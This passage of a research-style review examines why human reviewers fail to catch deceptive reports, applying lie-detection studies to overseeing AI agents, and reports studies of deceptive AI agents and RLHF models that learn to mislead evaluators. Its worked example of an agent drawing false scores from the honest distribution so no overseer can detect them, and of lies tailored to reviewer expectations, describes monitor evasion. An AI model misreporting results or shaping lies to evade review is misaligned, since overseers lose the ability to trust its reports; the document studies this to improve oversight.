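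When a cue was uninformative, accompanying honest denials exactly half the time, participants who expected honesty judged 67% of denials true, and those who expected lying judged 41% true. The more informative the cue, the less the expectation mattered. Street's account predicts both results. The experiment shows that truth bias can reverse, but because participants had to judge every denial, it can't show what people do when nobody asks them to judge, which is the situation the truth-default is about.

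The reversal is also harder to produce with real speakers. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, Street and Richardson (2014) told participants that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers would be truthful, and recorded their impressions moment by moment. The forecasts influenced early impressions, but a truth bias then developed in all three groups. Even participants told to expect only 20% truthful speakers did not lean towards "lie" in their final verdicts. Levine reports never having seen such a lean in his own data. Street points to police officers, who expect people to lie to them and do lean towards "lie" in some studies. However, the experts in Bond and DePaulo's pooled studies still called slightly more than half of statements true.

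For most AI oversight, the two theories predict the same behaviour: a reviewer who has seen mostly honest reports and has little evidence about the current one will believe it. Their predictions differ when the reviewer knows that an agent's reports are usually misleading and has only the text to judge by. Street would expect the reviewer to reject most of the reports, so accuracy would rise as lies became more common, reversing the slope of the Park-Levine formula. Levine would expect the reviewer to keep believing too many of them, so accuracy would fall.

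They may also differ on smaller changes. If an agent's error rate went from 5% to 10%, a reviewer who makes informed guesses should become slightly more doubtful of every report, while a reviewer in the truth-default would keep believing reports as before until some trigger crossed the threshold.

The theories also suggest different remedies. Street recommends letting people answer "unsure", which reduced or removed the truth bias in experiments. A code reviewer could use that option to hold back a change until someone had checked it. But if Levine is right, the option won't help a reviewer who has never considered that the summary might be false, so something has to prompt that thought first.

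Neither theory implies that people always use the best evidence they have. Street describes a 2013 experiment by Bond and colleagues in which the speaker's incentives perfectly indicated whether a statement was a lie. People were almost always right when they knew only the incentives, but their accuracy fell to just under 80% when they could also observe the speaker's behaviour. A reviewer who sees both a log and a persuasive summary might similarly do worse than one who sees only the log, though people in the experiment were judging human speakers rather than reading reports.

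The dispute is still open. Levine and Street (2024) compare their theories in *Lie–truth judgments*. Peebles and Street (2024) note in *Combining individuating and context-general cues in lie detection* that no account had yet explained how basic processes such as storing and retrieving memories lead people to judge a statement as truth or lie.

### Does a warning make a better monitor?

Some people who check AI systems know they are looking for deception. A safety tester whose job is to find false reports is hardly in the truth-default, at least at first, so Clare's 4% has little bearing on that tester. It is more relevant to ordinary users and code reviewers, whom nobody has warned.

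Even so, telling people to look for lies has a modest effect. In Clare's job-interview experiment, the researchers warned about a third of the students that the applicant might be deceptive and asked them to try to tell whether she was lying. The warning raised the average number of thoughts about honesty from 0.57 to 1.17 per person, while the students listed about seven relevant thoughts each.

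Suspicion also doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. Levine reports that warnings reduce truth bias without removing it. People who have been warned catch more lies but also reject more truths, and the two effects cancel out in experiments with equal numbers of lies and truths. Suspicion lowers the judge's threshold for saying "lie" without making lies easier to tell from truths.

Whether the extra lies caught offset the extra false alarms depends on how common lies are. Suppose that a warning makes Bond and DePaulo's judges 10 percentage points more likely to say "lie" whether the statement is true or false, so that they flag 57% of lies and 49% of truths. If half the statements are lies, their accuracy stays at 54%. If only 10 of 1,000 reports are deceptive, they would catch one more deceptive report and wrongly flag 99 more honest ones. They would flag about 491 reports in all,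 including about 6 of the 10 deceptive ones, whereas opening the logs for 491 randomly chosen reports would find about 5.

One set of experiments suggests that distrust can make people worse at detecting lies. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel and colleagues (2020) found that people who had been led to feel trust judged liars as more deceitful than truth-tellers, while people led to feel distrust judged truth-tellers as more deceitful. They attribute this partly to distrustful people relying more on false beliefs about the signs of lying.

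Levine doubts this, because relying on nearly worthless signs such as averted gaze should bring accuracy close to chance, not far below it. Levine suspects that the choice of speakers skewed the result, since some honest people seem shifty and some liars seem sincere, and a study with only a few speakers can easily include too many of them. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, stand by the finding. Levine's explanation seems more likely, because accuracy stays close to chance across hundreds of other studies, but neither side's evidence suggests that distrust alone helps.

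Suspicion can help when it leads to a better search. Levine argues that deliberate scrutiny works much better when people can check facts, weigh motives and draw on what they already know. A reviewer with access to the log can resolve a false alarm in a few minutes by checking it. Merely questioning the speaker is less useful. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which people who hear a speaker answer questions become more inclined to believe the speaker but no more accurate, unless the questions are chosen to bring out useful information. If the effect carries over to AI systems, asking an agent "are you sure?" could reassure the reviewer without testing the agent's claim.

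These experiments were too short to show how long a warning lasts. Clare's students had to stay alert for ten minutes, while a monitor may read reports for months. If Levine's sequence is right, a monitor returns to belief after each search that finds nothing, and when deception is rare, nearly every search will find nothing. A monitor who is suspicious on the first day could therefore be back in the truth-default within weeks.

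### Does the default extend to AI systems?

*Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the theory to AI, misinformation and automated fact-checking. The essay begins with students who used references an AI system had made up and recent experiments that used AI to detect deception. Levine argues that most information is accurate enough to rely on and that fact-checking is the best way to find out when it isn't. But people don't think about accuracy without a trigger, so they remain vulnerable to misinformation.

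The made-up references fit the theory well. An invented reference can have plausible authors, a plausible title and a real journal, so it looks like the other entries in the list. Anyone could expose it in a minute by searching a library catalogue, but nothing about it gives them a reason to. The essay applies the theory but doesn't test whether people also believe machines by default.

Believing by default may work less well with AI systems than with people. Levine's case for believing people rests partly on the idea that they are honest unless they have a reason not to be. A language model can invent a reference without any such reason, so a reader who believes a statement because they see no motive to lie is using a rule that works for people but may fail for machines. Believing by default also does more harm when false statements are common. In the demanding file-review tests by Smyth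 and colleagues, more than half of all runs ended in a misleading report, a far higher rate than Levine assumes for ordinary conversation.

On the other hand, many people have heard that AI systems make things up. If Street is right, knowing this should lower their confidence in everything a system tells them, at least where they have no better evidence. On Levine's theory, it could act as a third-party warning. But a permanent notice that a chatbot can make mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it gives readers no more reason to check the reported 83 than any other number on the page.

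## How does the plausibility of a statement change the chance that it is questioned?

When nothing else prompts readers to check a statement, they mostly accept it if it sounds right and look again if it sounds odd. This habit works only if false statements sound odder than true ones. Probability theory shows when false statements should sound odder, and experiments, nearly all with human liars, give some idea of how often they do.

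### How much suspicion should a report raise?

The rule for updating a suspicion is a single multiplication:

odds of a lie after hearing a statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose 5% of an agent's reports are deceptive, so the odds of a lie before the reviewer reads any particular report are 1 to 19. Honest scores follow the reviewer's bell curve, centred on 82 with a standard deviation of 3. To get a likelihood ratio, the reviewer also needs some idea of what deceptive reports look like. Suppose they follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 85, because agents that lie tend to exaggerate a little. (This second curve is invented, and a different one would give different numbers.)

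| True score | Reported score | Surprise (standard deviations from 82) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a lie, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 79 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 79 | 83 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 4.3% |
| 60 | 81 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 2.2% |
| 79 | 97 | 5.0 | 90 | 83% |

The false 83 makes the reviewer slightly less suspicious, because honest agents report 83 a little more often than dishonest ones do. The 97 makes the reviewer more suspicious, because dishonest agents report it ninety times as often as honest ones, though still rarely.

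A surprising statement is suspicious only when it is surprising in a way that would benefit a liar. A reported score of 67 is as far from 82 as a reported 97, but its likelihood ratio is about 0.004, because an agent that exaggerates its scores would almost never report a 67.

### Why surprise matters more than size

Most reviewers will probably use a rule of thumb instead of calculating likelihood ratios. For example, they might query any score more than two standard deviations from what they expect, which here means below 76 or above 88. A reviewer using this rule would query the 97 but accept the 83, which is closer to the expected score than the true score of 79.

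The same reviewer would accept a reported score of 81 from an agent whose true score was 60, because 81 is only one point from the expected score. This misstatement is larger than the false 97.

The size of a falsehood matters indirectly, because adding more to an ordinary score makes the report more surprising. If true scores vary around 82 as expected and an agent adds 4 points to each, the reviewer would query about 25% of its reports. If the agent adds 18 points, the reviewer would query practically all of them. This is probably why people treat "small" and "plausible" as the same thing. However, a small falsehood can be implausible, or a large one plausible, when the truth is itself unusual or when the agent chooses its figure to match what the reviewer expects.

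The rule of thumb is also rather weak. If the two curves above hold and 50 of 1,000 reports are deceptive, a reviewer following the rule would catch 8 of the deceptive reports and wrongly query 43 honest ones. Querying only the surprisingly high scores would still catch 8, but would wrongly query 22 honest reports instead of 43.

Real scores don't follow a bell curve that far from the middle. An agent may honestly report 97 because it made a breakthrough or because test questions leaked into its training data. A 97 is worth checking in any case, but a reviewer who treated every such score as a lie would accuse some honest agents.

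### When a plausible lie gives no warning

A lie gives the reviewer no evidence of dishonesty when its likelihood ratio is 1, meaning that dishonest and honest agents are equally likely to make that report. With the curves above, this happens at a score of 83.5. A report with a lower score reassures the reviewer, whether or not it is true.

An agent could meet this condition with every report it makes. Suppose it never runs the test and instead picks a score at random from those that other agents honestly reported for similar runs. Its false scores would then have the same distribution as honest ones, so every likelihood ratio would be 1. Even a skilled and suspicious overseer could not tell the false scores from the honest ones by looking at the numbers, and the chance of a lie would stay at the base rate.

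A dishonest agent would be making a mistake if it always reported the most expected score. If deceptive reports clustered around 82 with a standard deviation of only 1, a report of 82 would be three times as common among dishonest agents as among honest ones, and it should raise the reviewer's estimate that the agent is dishonest from 5% to 14%. But the reviewer could make this inference only if they knew that dishonest agents behave that way.

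*A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021), which models agents that may lie to one another, includes listeners with this kind of knowledge. A liar in the model starts from what the listener seems to believe and shifts it in a convenient direction. A "smart" listener guesses both what the speaker really thinks and what the speaker wants the listener to think, then compares the message with both. The likelihood ratio for a lie rises as the message gets closer to what the speaker wants believed and further from what the speaker probably thinks. This refinement is sensible, but liars could find ways around it or exploit it.

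A report has limited value as evidence even when nothing about it seems suspicious. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic science, derives the limit from a "lie factor", the probability that someone reports an event that didn't happen divided by the probability that they report one that did. If an agent's lie factor for successful tests is one-twentieth, its report of a success can multiply the odds that its technique works by at most 20, even if seeing the success directly would multiply them by a million. A more impressive claim doesn't raise this limit, but an overseer can get stronger evidence by opening the log.

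### Do people judge statements this way?

Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, varied people's prior expectations directly. In their study, 212 students played a marble game against a computer that they thought was another person. In each round, the sender drew ten marbles from a box and told the receiver how many were red. Both players could see whether the box was 20%, 50% or 80% red, but only the sender saw the ten marbles. In one version, the sender earned a point for every red marble reported if the receiver accepted the report. A sender caught lying lost 5 points, as did a receiver who made a false accusation.

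Receivers used the contents of the box to decide which reports to reject. The report they were most willing to accept was 3.9 red marbles when the box was 20% red, 5.1 when it was 50% red and 5.8 when it was 80% red. Since Oey and colleagues assigned students to the boxes at random, this is good evidence that expectations affect which statements people question. However, the most acceptable report rose by only about 2 marbles, while the average number of red marbles in an honest draw would have risen from 2 to 8.

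The students also took the sender's interests into account. When the box was half red, the most acceptable report was 3.6 if the sender gained from high numbers and 6.6 if the sender gained from low ones. They were most suspicious of surprising reports that would benefit a lying sender, which is consistent with the updating rule.

Unlike most people who oversee AI systems, the students in this game were paid to think about lying. The results show how people use plausibility once they are looking for lies, but are weak evidence about a code reviewer who hasn't thought of the possibility. The students could also see the right expectation on the screen, whereas a reviewer has to form one from experience.

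The senders' behaviour is more worrying for overseers, because they fitted their lies to what the receiver would find believable. When they gained from high numbers and had drawn five red marbles, their false reports averaged 4.8 with the 20% box, 5.5 with the 50% box and 6.3 with the 80% box. The average for the 20% box was slightly lower than the truth. Some of these reports may have been slips, since Oey and colleagues counted every false number as a lie. But five or more red marbles come up only about 3% of the time with that box, so even an honest sender had some reason to fear an accusation.

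In *Lies are crafted to the audience*, Oey and Vul (2021) tested whether senders fitted their lies to the receiver or just to what seemed reasonable to themselves. Receivers saw only part of the box, through a window, while senders saw the whole box and knew what the window showed. Among 258 students, the size of the lies depended mainly on what the receiver could see and very little on the true contents of the box. Students also lied more often when the window made high numbers look normal.

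An AI agent can often see the project's earlier results, so it has much the same information about what its reviewer expects. The marble games did not test whether agents use that information, because the only computer in them was the opponent.

### Plausibility without evidence

A statement can seem more plausible for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as repetition, although the updating rule assumes that plausibility reflects what the listener knows about the world. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino gave students lists of sixty plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared on every list. On a seven-point scale, students' confidence in the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while their confidence in the others stayed the same. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found the effect even for statements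 that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that the short plaid skirt worn by Scots is called a sari.

The researchers chose which statements to repeat, so these experiments also show cause and effect. The rise is small, about half a point out of seven, and warnings weaken it, as Jalbert and colleagues noted. Still, a reviewer who sees the figure 83 in an agent's progress update, summary and final table may find it a little more believable by the third time, even though all three come from the same source.

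People may also take a statement's internal consistency as a sign of truth. In *The source of the truth bias*, Street and Masip (2015) had 83 students watch speakers answer three questions about a filmed theft and give a verdict after each answer. The share of "truth" verdicts fell from 61% after the first answer to 54% after the third, whether the students saw the answers in the original order or in reverse. The students became no better at telling liars from truth-tellers. In later experiments, Street and Masip found that the bias reflected whether a statement seemed internally consistent, and that extra time to think didn't explain the fall. Internal consistency is a poor test of an AI agent's report, because an agent that starts from a false figure can easily make the other figures agree with it.

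### Are lies less plausible than the truth?

Evidence from human speakers suggests that many liars are less plausible than honest speakers, which makes plausibility of some use as a sign of lying. In their 2003 review of cues to deception, DePaulo and colleagues found nine estimates of this difference. On average, true accounts were more plausible than false ones by 0.23 standard deviations. Someone who always chose the more plausible of one true and one false account would be right about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, but of the 50 cues that researchers had examined more than five times, only seven separated true accounts from false ones better.

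Vrij, Deeb and colleagues (2021), in *Plausibility*, reanalysed five of their own data sets, covering 885 speakers, and found much larger differences. In each experiment, some people described something true while others made up an equivalent story. Coders rated "how likely it is that the activities happened in the way described" from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Speakers | What they described |
|---|---|---|
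| Leal and colleagues, 2015 | 83 | A theft, loss or damage |
| Leal and colleagues, 2019 | 150 | A trip in the past year |
| Deeb and colleagues, 2020 | 243 | A significant event in the past two years |
| Vrij, Leal, Deeb and colleagues, 2020 | 208 | A trip they intended to make |
| Vrij, Leal, Fisher and colleagues, 2020 | 201 | A trip in the past year |

True accounts were more plausible in all five, by 0.71 to 1.18 standard deviations. Choosing the more plausible account from a pair would give the right answer 69% to 80% of the time. Ordinary judges in Bond and DePaulo's pooled studies would be right about 56% of the time.

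It isn't clear why these figures differ from 0.23. The interviews may have given the coders more material. In some of the experiments, for instance, the interviewer first showed certain speakers an example of a very detailed account, which encourages people to say more.

Vrij and colleagues nevertheless advised against using plausibility to assess real statements for now, mainly because it is subjective and so they couldn't tell practitioners how to judge it. When they compared plausibility ratings with features a coder can count, they found that details, complications and verifiable sources explained about 37% of the variation in the ratings on average. This finding is correlational, so it doesn't show that adding a complication to a story would make people believe it.

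These five experiments also provide limited evidence about low-grade deception, because all the liars invented a whole experience and the coders rated its plausibility. None of the experiments varied how plausible a lie was and then measured whether readers questioned it. They show that people who make up a story tend to make up a slightly odd one. An average difference in plausibility, however large, does not help readers catch the lies that coders rated as highly as the truth, which are the ones that most need catching.

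A year later, three of the same researchers were more positive about plausibility as a cue. Vrij, Fisher and Leal (2022), in *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, called it perhaps the easiest verbal cue to judge during an interview, and noted that officials in Australia and the European Union already used it to assess asylum seekers. They knew of no research on whether liars can deliberately make their stories more plausible, but doubted that liars would succeed, because nobody can give them concrete instructions for doing so.

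That seems too optimistic. The senders in the marble game needed no instructions to choose numbers their audience would find believable. A number is much easier to adjust than a story about a holiday, but many of the important claims in an AI agent's report are numbers or equally short statements, such as "the tests passed" or "the files contained no errors".

### What context adds

In an example from Vrij and colleagues' own data, a speaker told a false story about a businessman flying from Tokyo to Barcelona for less than 48 hours to see the sights. The speaker gave plenty of detail, mentioned difficulties in planning the trip and could show a hotel reservation. The story still sounded implausible because hardly anyone flies that far for so short a holiday. A reader would have to know how long the flight is to notice this.

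Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, objects to calling plausibility a cue. In Levine's sense, a cue is something an observer can count or time, and it stays the same whoever is observing, whereas plausibility depends on what the judge knows. For example, if an article reports 36% accuracy at detecting lies, anyone can see that this is poor, but someone who knows the research can also see that it is three standard deviations below the average of earlier studies and that few known mechanisms would push accuracy below chance.

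In 2010 J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw tested how much such knowledge helps by giving useful background to some judges and not to others. For example, some judges learned that a quiz was very difficult before deciding whether someone with a high score had cheated on it. According to Vrij and colleagues, judges with background information were right 75% of the time, compared with 57% for those without it. Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010), a page by a company that teaches interrogation, quotes Blair and colleagues as saying that they varied only the contextual information in all but one of their ten studies. The speakers' behaviour therefore can't explain the improvement.

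If the judges were equally accurate on truths and lies, raising their accuracy from 57% to 75% would increase the likelihood ratio of a "lie" verdict from about 1.3 to 3. If 5% of statements were lies, the share of correct accusations would rise from about 7% to 14%. This is a large improvement for a measure that takes so little effort, but most accusations would still be wrong.

People can also use background knowledge they already have, without a briefing. Social Science Space's *putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) reports Levine's account of a 2001 study in which students judged interviews with close to chance accuracy, but reached 69% when the interviews were about issues on their own campus.

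Context helps because it narrows what the judge expects an honest person to say. Similarly, how plausible the agent's false test score seems depends on what the reviewer knows. A reviewer who knows that this model had less training data than earlier ones might expect a score of 80, with a standard deviation of 1. The true score of 79 is still one standard deviation away, but the false 83 is now three, so a reviewer who queries anything more than two standard deviations away would catch it.

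Background information can also mislead. In *Beyond 50%*, O'Connor, Lyon and colleagues (2024) found that adults judged children's reports of an event more accurately when they had information about the event and how someone might have coached the child. But specific details of the coaching also made the adults lean towards answering "lie". When 100 people received a simpler version of the information, this bias disappeared and accuracy dropped only slightly. Reviewers of an AI agent's work might develop a similar bias if a safety team told them exactly how the agent had misreported its results in the past.

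A reviewer's expectations are unreliable if their source is unreliable. If the reviewer expects 82 because the same agent reported scores around 82 for its last ten runs, and the agent inflated those too, then inflated scores will look normal and an accurate one will look disappointing. Levine advises interviewers to investigate before asking questions and to keep revising their judgements of plausibility as they learn new facts. For someone reviewing an AI agent's work, this would mean forming an expectation from logs and independent tests before reading the agent's summary.

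### Lies inside mostly true accounts

Most of these experiments compare wholly true statements with wholly invented ones. Outside the laboratory, people often lie by changing part of a true story. Researchers call the false parts embedded lies. A story with an embedded lie is the closest parallel in the human research to an AI agent's report that is accurate except for one figure.

Verigin (2019), in *The Effect of Embedded Lies on the Verbal Quality of Statements*, surveyed 194 people about how they lie. Those who considered themselves good liars named embedding lies in otherwise true accounts as their most common strategy. In an experiment, 144 people each gave an account that was partly true and partly false. They gave more detail in a lie when it had true parts on either side than when it sat between other lies. They also gave less detail in a true opening when a lie followed. Speakers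 thus evened out the quality of their accounts so that the false parts wouldn't stand out.

Embedding a lie in a true story only partly evened out the differences between true and false passages. In an experiment with 111 people, Verigin found that lies embedded in true stories were no richer in detail than lies in invented stories. When the rest of the story was true, false passages still differed from true ones in detail, clarity and plausibility.

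If a lie is slightly worse than the truth around it, a judge could look for it by comparing one part of a statement with another part that is known to be true. Verigin tested this technique with 148 people, and instructions to make the comparison didn't improve their accuracy. Differences that appear when coders score many statements may be too small for a person to notice in a single statement.

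Computers have not done much better. In *When lies are mostly truthful* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025), 1,042 people each wrote a true account of something that had happened to them, such as a job interview or a car accident, and a version with lies that would benefit them. They then marked the false parts. On average, a deceptive version contained five lies, which made up about a third of its words. People based 36% of these lies on things that had happened to them.

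Loconte and Kleinberg trained several programs to tell the two versions apart. The best, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B language model, was right 64% of the time. It flagged 73% of the deceptive texts and 45% of the true ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6. If 5% of texts were deceptive, about 8% of its flags would be correct.

Another program had reached 79% accuracy on three earlier collections of true and false statements, but only 56% on these. Embedding may not account for the whole drop, because the earlier collections also included opinions and plans for the future, and such programs often do worse on kinds of text they weren't trained on. The comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

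The study provides some evidence that partial lies are harder to detect. Texts that the Llama model classified correctly contained 5.3 embedded lies on average, compared with 4.4 for those it got wrong, and the model gave slightly higher probabilities of deception to texts with more lies. But these are correlations, and the one between the number of lies and the model's probability is only 0.10. The writers chose how much to change, and those who changed more may have differed in other ways. Loconte and Kleinberg also review an earlier study with a similar result, in which complications in a story distinguished true accounts from complete inventions better than from partly false ones.

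The line between true and deceptive texts is also less clear than the labels suggest. Loconte and Kleinberg review another study in which people wrote honest or deceptive descriptions of their friends and then marked which parts were false. The writers marked 37% of the deceptive texts as false, but also 29% of the supposedly honest ones. Loconte and Kleinberg think flaws in the design may explain part of this result. If the 29% figure is even partly right, some of the "errors" that judges make in such experiments are reactions to real falsehoods in texts the researchers labelled true.

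Lies took up a third of the words in these texts. An agent's 1,000-word report in which only the score is false would be much closer to an honest report than any of them. If detection does get harder as the false part shrinks, the wording would give almost no evidence of whether the report is honest.

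## How well do people catch false statements made by AI systems?

When people know that one of two AI agents may be lying, they identify the liar about as often as people identify human liars. People often accept a wrong answer that an AI system argues for if nobody has told them the right one, even when the system has been wrong every time before.

### Picking out the deceptive agent

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game that visitors to an Italian science festival played over three days. The player reads a short case file, such as one about an offensive email sent from the festival's own account, and questions two AI agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each agent answers up to four questions and cannot see the other's answers. Both are instructed to get the player to shut down the other agent. One must answer truthfully, and the other is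 allowed to lie. The player chooses which agent to shut down, and the game reveals which one was deceptive.

Players were right in 235 of the 415 games they finished, or 56.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time, so the players probably noticed something, but not much. Their score is almost exactly what Bond and DePaulo's pooled results predict for someone who has to pick out the lie from one lie and one truth (56%), although the festival players had more to go on because they could compare several answers from each agent.

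Asking more questions didn't seem to help. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. In about 65% of games, players asked both agents much the same questions, which made no significant difference. Players accused an agent in 37% of games, and were right in only 51% of those, compared with 60% of the others. An accusation gives the agent a chance to deny it convincingly, but players who made one may also have already settled on the wrong agent.

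Asking about specific facts, such as timestamps and access logs, didn't help either. The crimes were fictional, so players could ask an agent about a log but couldn't open it to check the answer. This makes the result less discouraging for AI oversight than it sounds.

The deceptive agent's wording did differ. Its answers were slightly shorter (71 words on average, compared with 75), contained about twice as many hedges such as "perhaps", and asked the player a question in return three times as often. Candussio and colleagues used these features, along with trailing dots, to train a logistic regression, a formula that weighs several features to estimate a probability. It identified the deceptive agent in 75.6% of games not used in training. Questions to the player had the most weight in the formula and length had the least, but choosing the agent that used fewer words would still have been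 right 60.8% of the time, more often than the players were.

The 19-point gap between the formula and the players is real, but the comparison is a little unfair because the formula, like those for human speakers, was trained on hundreds of cases with known answers. Nobody has shown that the formula would work on another model, in another language or with different instructions.

In the public game, players shared one computer and could replay a case, so the 415 games may not be fully independent. Players were of all ages and had nothing at stake. Accuracy ranged from 60% on the email case to 47% on one in which a villain impersonated a superhero, though differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Because the game told players that one agent might lie, it can't show whether they would have stopped assuming honesty on their own.

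### Taking advice from an AI that is wrong

People who ask an AI system a question have to decide whether to accept its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied that decision in four experiments with 3,563 conversations.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real one. They got about half right, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (certain). They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again. The researchers told the advisor which answer to defend, and told participants that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

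The first four conversations established the advisor's track record. A helpful advisor defended the right answer every time, a mixed advisor did so half the time, and an unhelpful advisor never did. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to the advisor's answer.

| Experiment and advisor | Average confidence before the fifth conversation | Correct answers shown after each conversation? | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
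|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | 95% | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, AI | 95% | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. They learned to rely less on the unhelpful advisor. But on the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, 61% still switched to the answer of an advisor they had just seen get four questions wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who were not shown the correct answers. About nine in ten switched, regardless of the advisor's record.

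The third experiment made the advisor's task much harder. For the last conversation, the researchers chose the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. They randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. With feedback, the helpful advisor succeeded 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

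The 67% is the share of people who gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of after an advisor that had been right four times argued against it. Feedback protected people from an advisor that was always wrong, but not from the errors of a normally reliable one. Someone reviewing a mostly honest AI agent is in much the same position, especially if every log they have opened so far has matched the agent's report.

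Some students in this experiment saw only a single line with the advisor's answer. Only 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who could discuss the question. People were therefore responding to the AI's arguments as well as its authority. They may be less persuaded by a short report that only states a score than by one that also explains why the score makes sense.

Students without feedback noticed some of the errors. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they adopted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. Yet those who had resisted the unhelpful advisor were no more wary of it in the fifth conversation. People seem able to reject a false statement without lowering their opinion of the speaker, perhaps because they aren't sure enough of their own answer to conclude that the speaker was wrong. A code reviewer who fixes an error in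 an agent's summary and moves on may likewise trust the agent as much as before.

After five conversations with feedback, the students in the first experiment also couldn't tell whether the unhelpful advisor had made errors or had been told to argue for wrong answers. On average, they rated the likelihood of errors at 5.7 out of 7 and the likelihood of such instructions at 5.9.

### Do people trust AI advisors more than human ones?

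In the fourth experiment, 263 adults took advice from either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback. Across all five conversations, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisors 65%. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first conversation, before it had a track record, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisors 50%. Trust in the AI started high, and the main effect of feedback was to reduce it when the AI made mistakes.

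Better arguments could explain most of the AI's lead, so these numbers don't show that people prefer machines as such. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors', and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. The human advisors were ordinary participants, many of whom had to defend an answer they had rejected themselves. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, for instance that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. The researchers called every advisor "an advisor" without saying which kind it was, although 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed that it was an AI. To isolate trust in machines, researchers would have to show people the same messages under different labels.

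The fourth experiment gave every group feedback, so the finding that people cannot learn which AI advisors to trust without feedback comes only from students at one American university.

### When does the truth have an advantage?

If false claims are harder to defend than true ones, people should be harder to persuade of them. Jones and colleagues found little sign of this in their first two experiments, where the last question was one participants had been unsure about. They then combined data from all four experiments, using 677 conversations in which an AI advisor disagreed with the participant and its record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. In these conversations, the AI persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and of false ones 71%.

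The AI's advantage when it was right depended almost entirely on how confident people had been in their own answers. Jones and colleagues estimate that, among participants who were 50% confident, the AI succeeded 83% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. At 90% confidence, the estimates are 77% and 60%.

| Confidence in own answer | True answers rejected | False answers rejected | Likelihood ratio of a rejection |
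|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 18% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 23% | 40% | 1.7 |

When a participant is 50% confident, their refusal to accept an answer is almost no evidence that the answer is false. At 90% confidence, it is better evidence than the average "lie" verdict on a human speaker, which has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Confidence made people who were right much harder to persuade but had little effect on people who were wrong. This is encouraging because participants were often overconfident. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

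These findings support the idea that people catch falsehoods by comparing them with what they already believe. Someone with only a vague expectation has little to compare a statement with, and will accept true and false ones about equally often. If a reviewer has no idea what a model like this one usually scores, a reported 97 will seem no stranger than 79. A reviewer who firmly expects about 82 can reject the 97, but that expectation won't help them catch a false 83.

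One reason for caution is that Jones and colleagues did not plan the combined analysis in advance. Another is that the AI conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, but almost never when it defended a true one, which may explain part of the overall advantage. Without the conversations in which the AI conceded, the overall advantage falls just short of statistical significance, although the effect of confidence remains. GPT-5, the newer of the two models, never conceded in 702 conversations.

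The advantage also appeared only when there was a conversation. Students who saw only the one-line answer accepted false answers as readily as true ones, even when they had been confident. Discussion may expose contradictions that people can't see in a bare claim. If so, asking an AI agent to justify a surprising result could be useful, despite the probing effect that Levine describes in people who question human speakers. But the discussions also made students far more likely to accept false answers.

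Most importantly, the comparison between true and false answers covers only conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant. Low-grade deception often confirms what a person already believes. The closest equivalent in these experiments would be an advisor that supports a participant's own wrong answer. The unhelpful advisors did that in two of their first four conversations, but the analysis of persuasion excludes those conversations.

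### Errors that survive inspection

Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments were not allowed to look anything up. The best-known study of people who could check an AI system's work is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Wen and colleagues compared two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training on raters' preferences, to see whether it makes a model's errors harder to catch.

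In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had chosen the right answer to a question about a long passage. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would take about 15 minutes on average. In the other task, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. They earned more for correct decisions.

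| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 percentage points |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 percentage points |

Wen and colleagues call these false-positive rates because the evaluators wrongly gave positive verdicts, but for a monitor looking for misstatements, those verdicts are misses. The hit rate fell from 59% to 35% on the passages and from 70% to 52% on the programs. The models hardly became more accurate.

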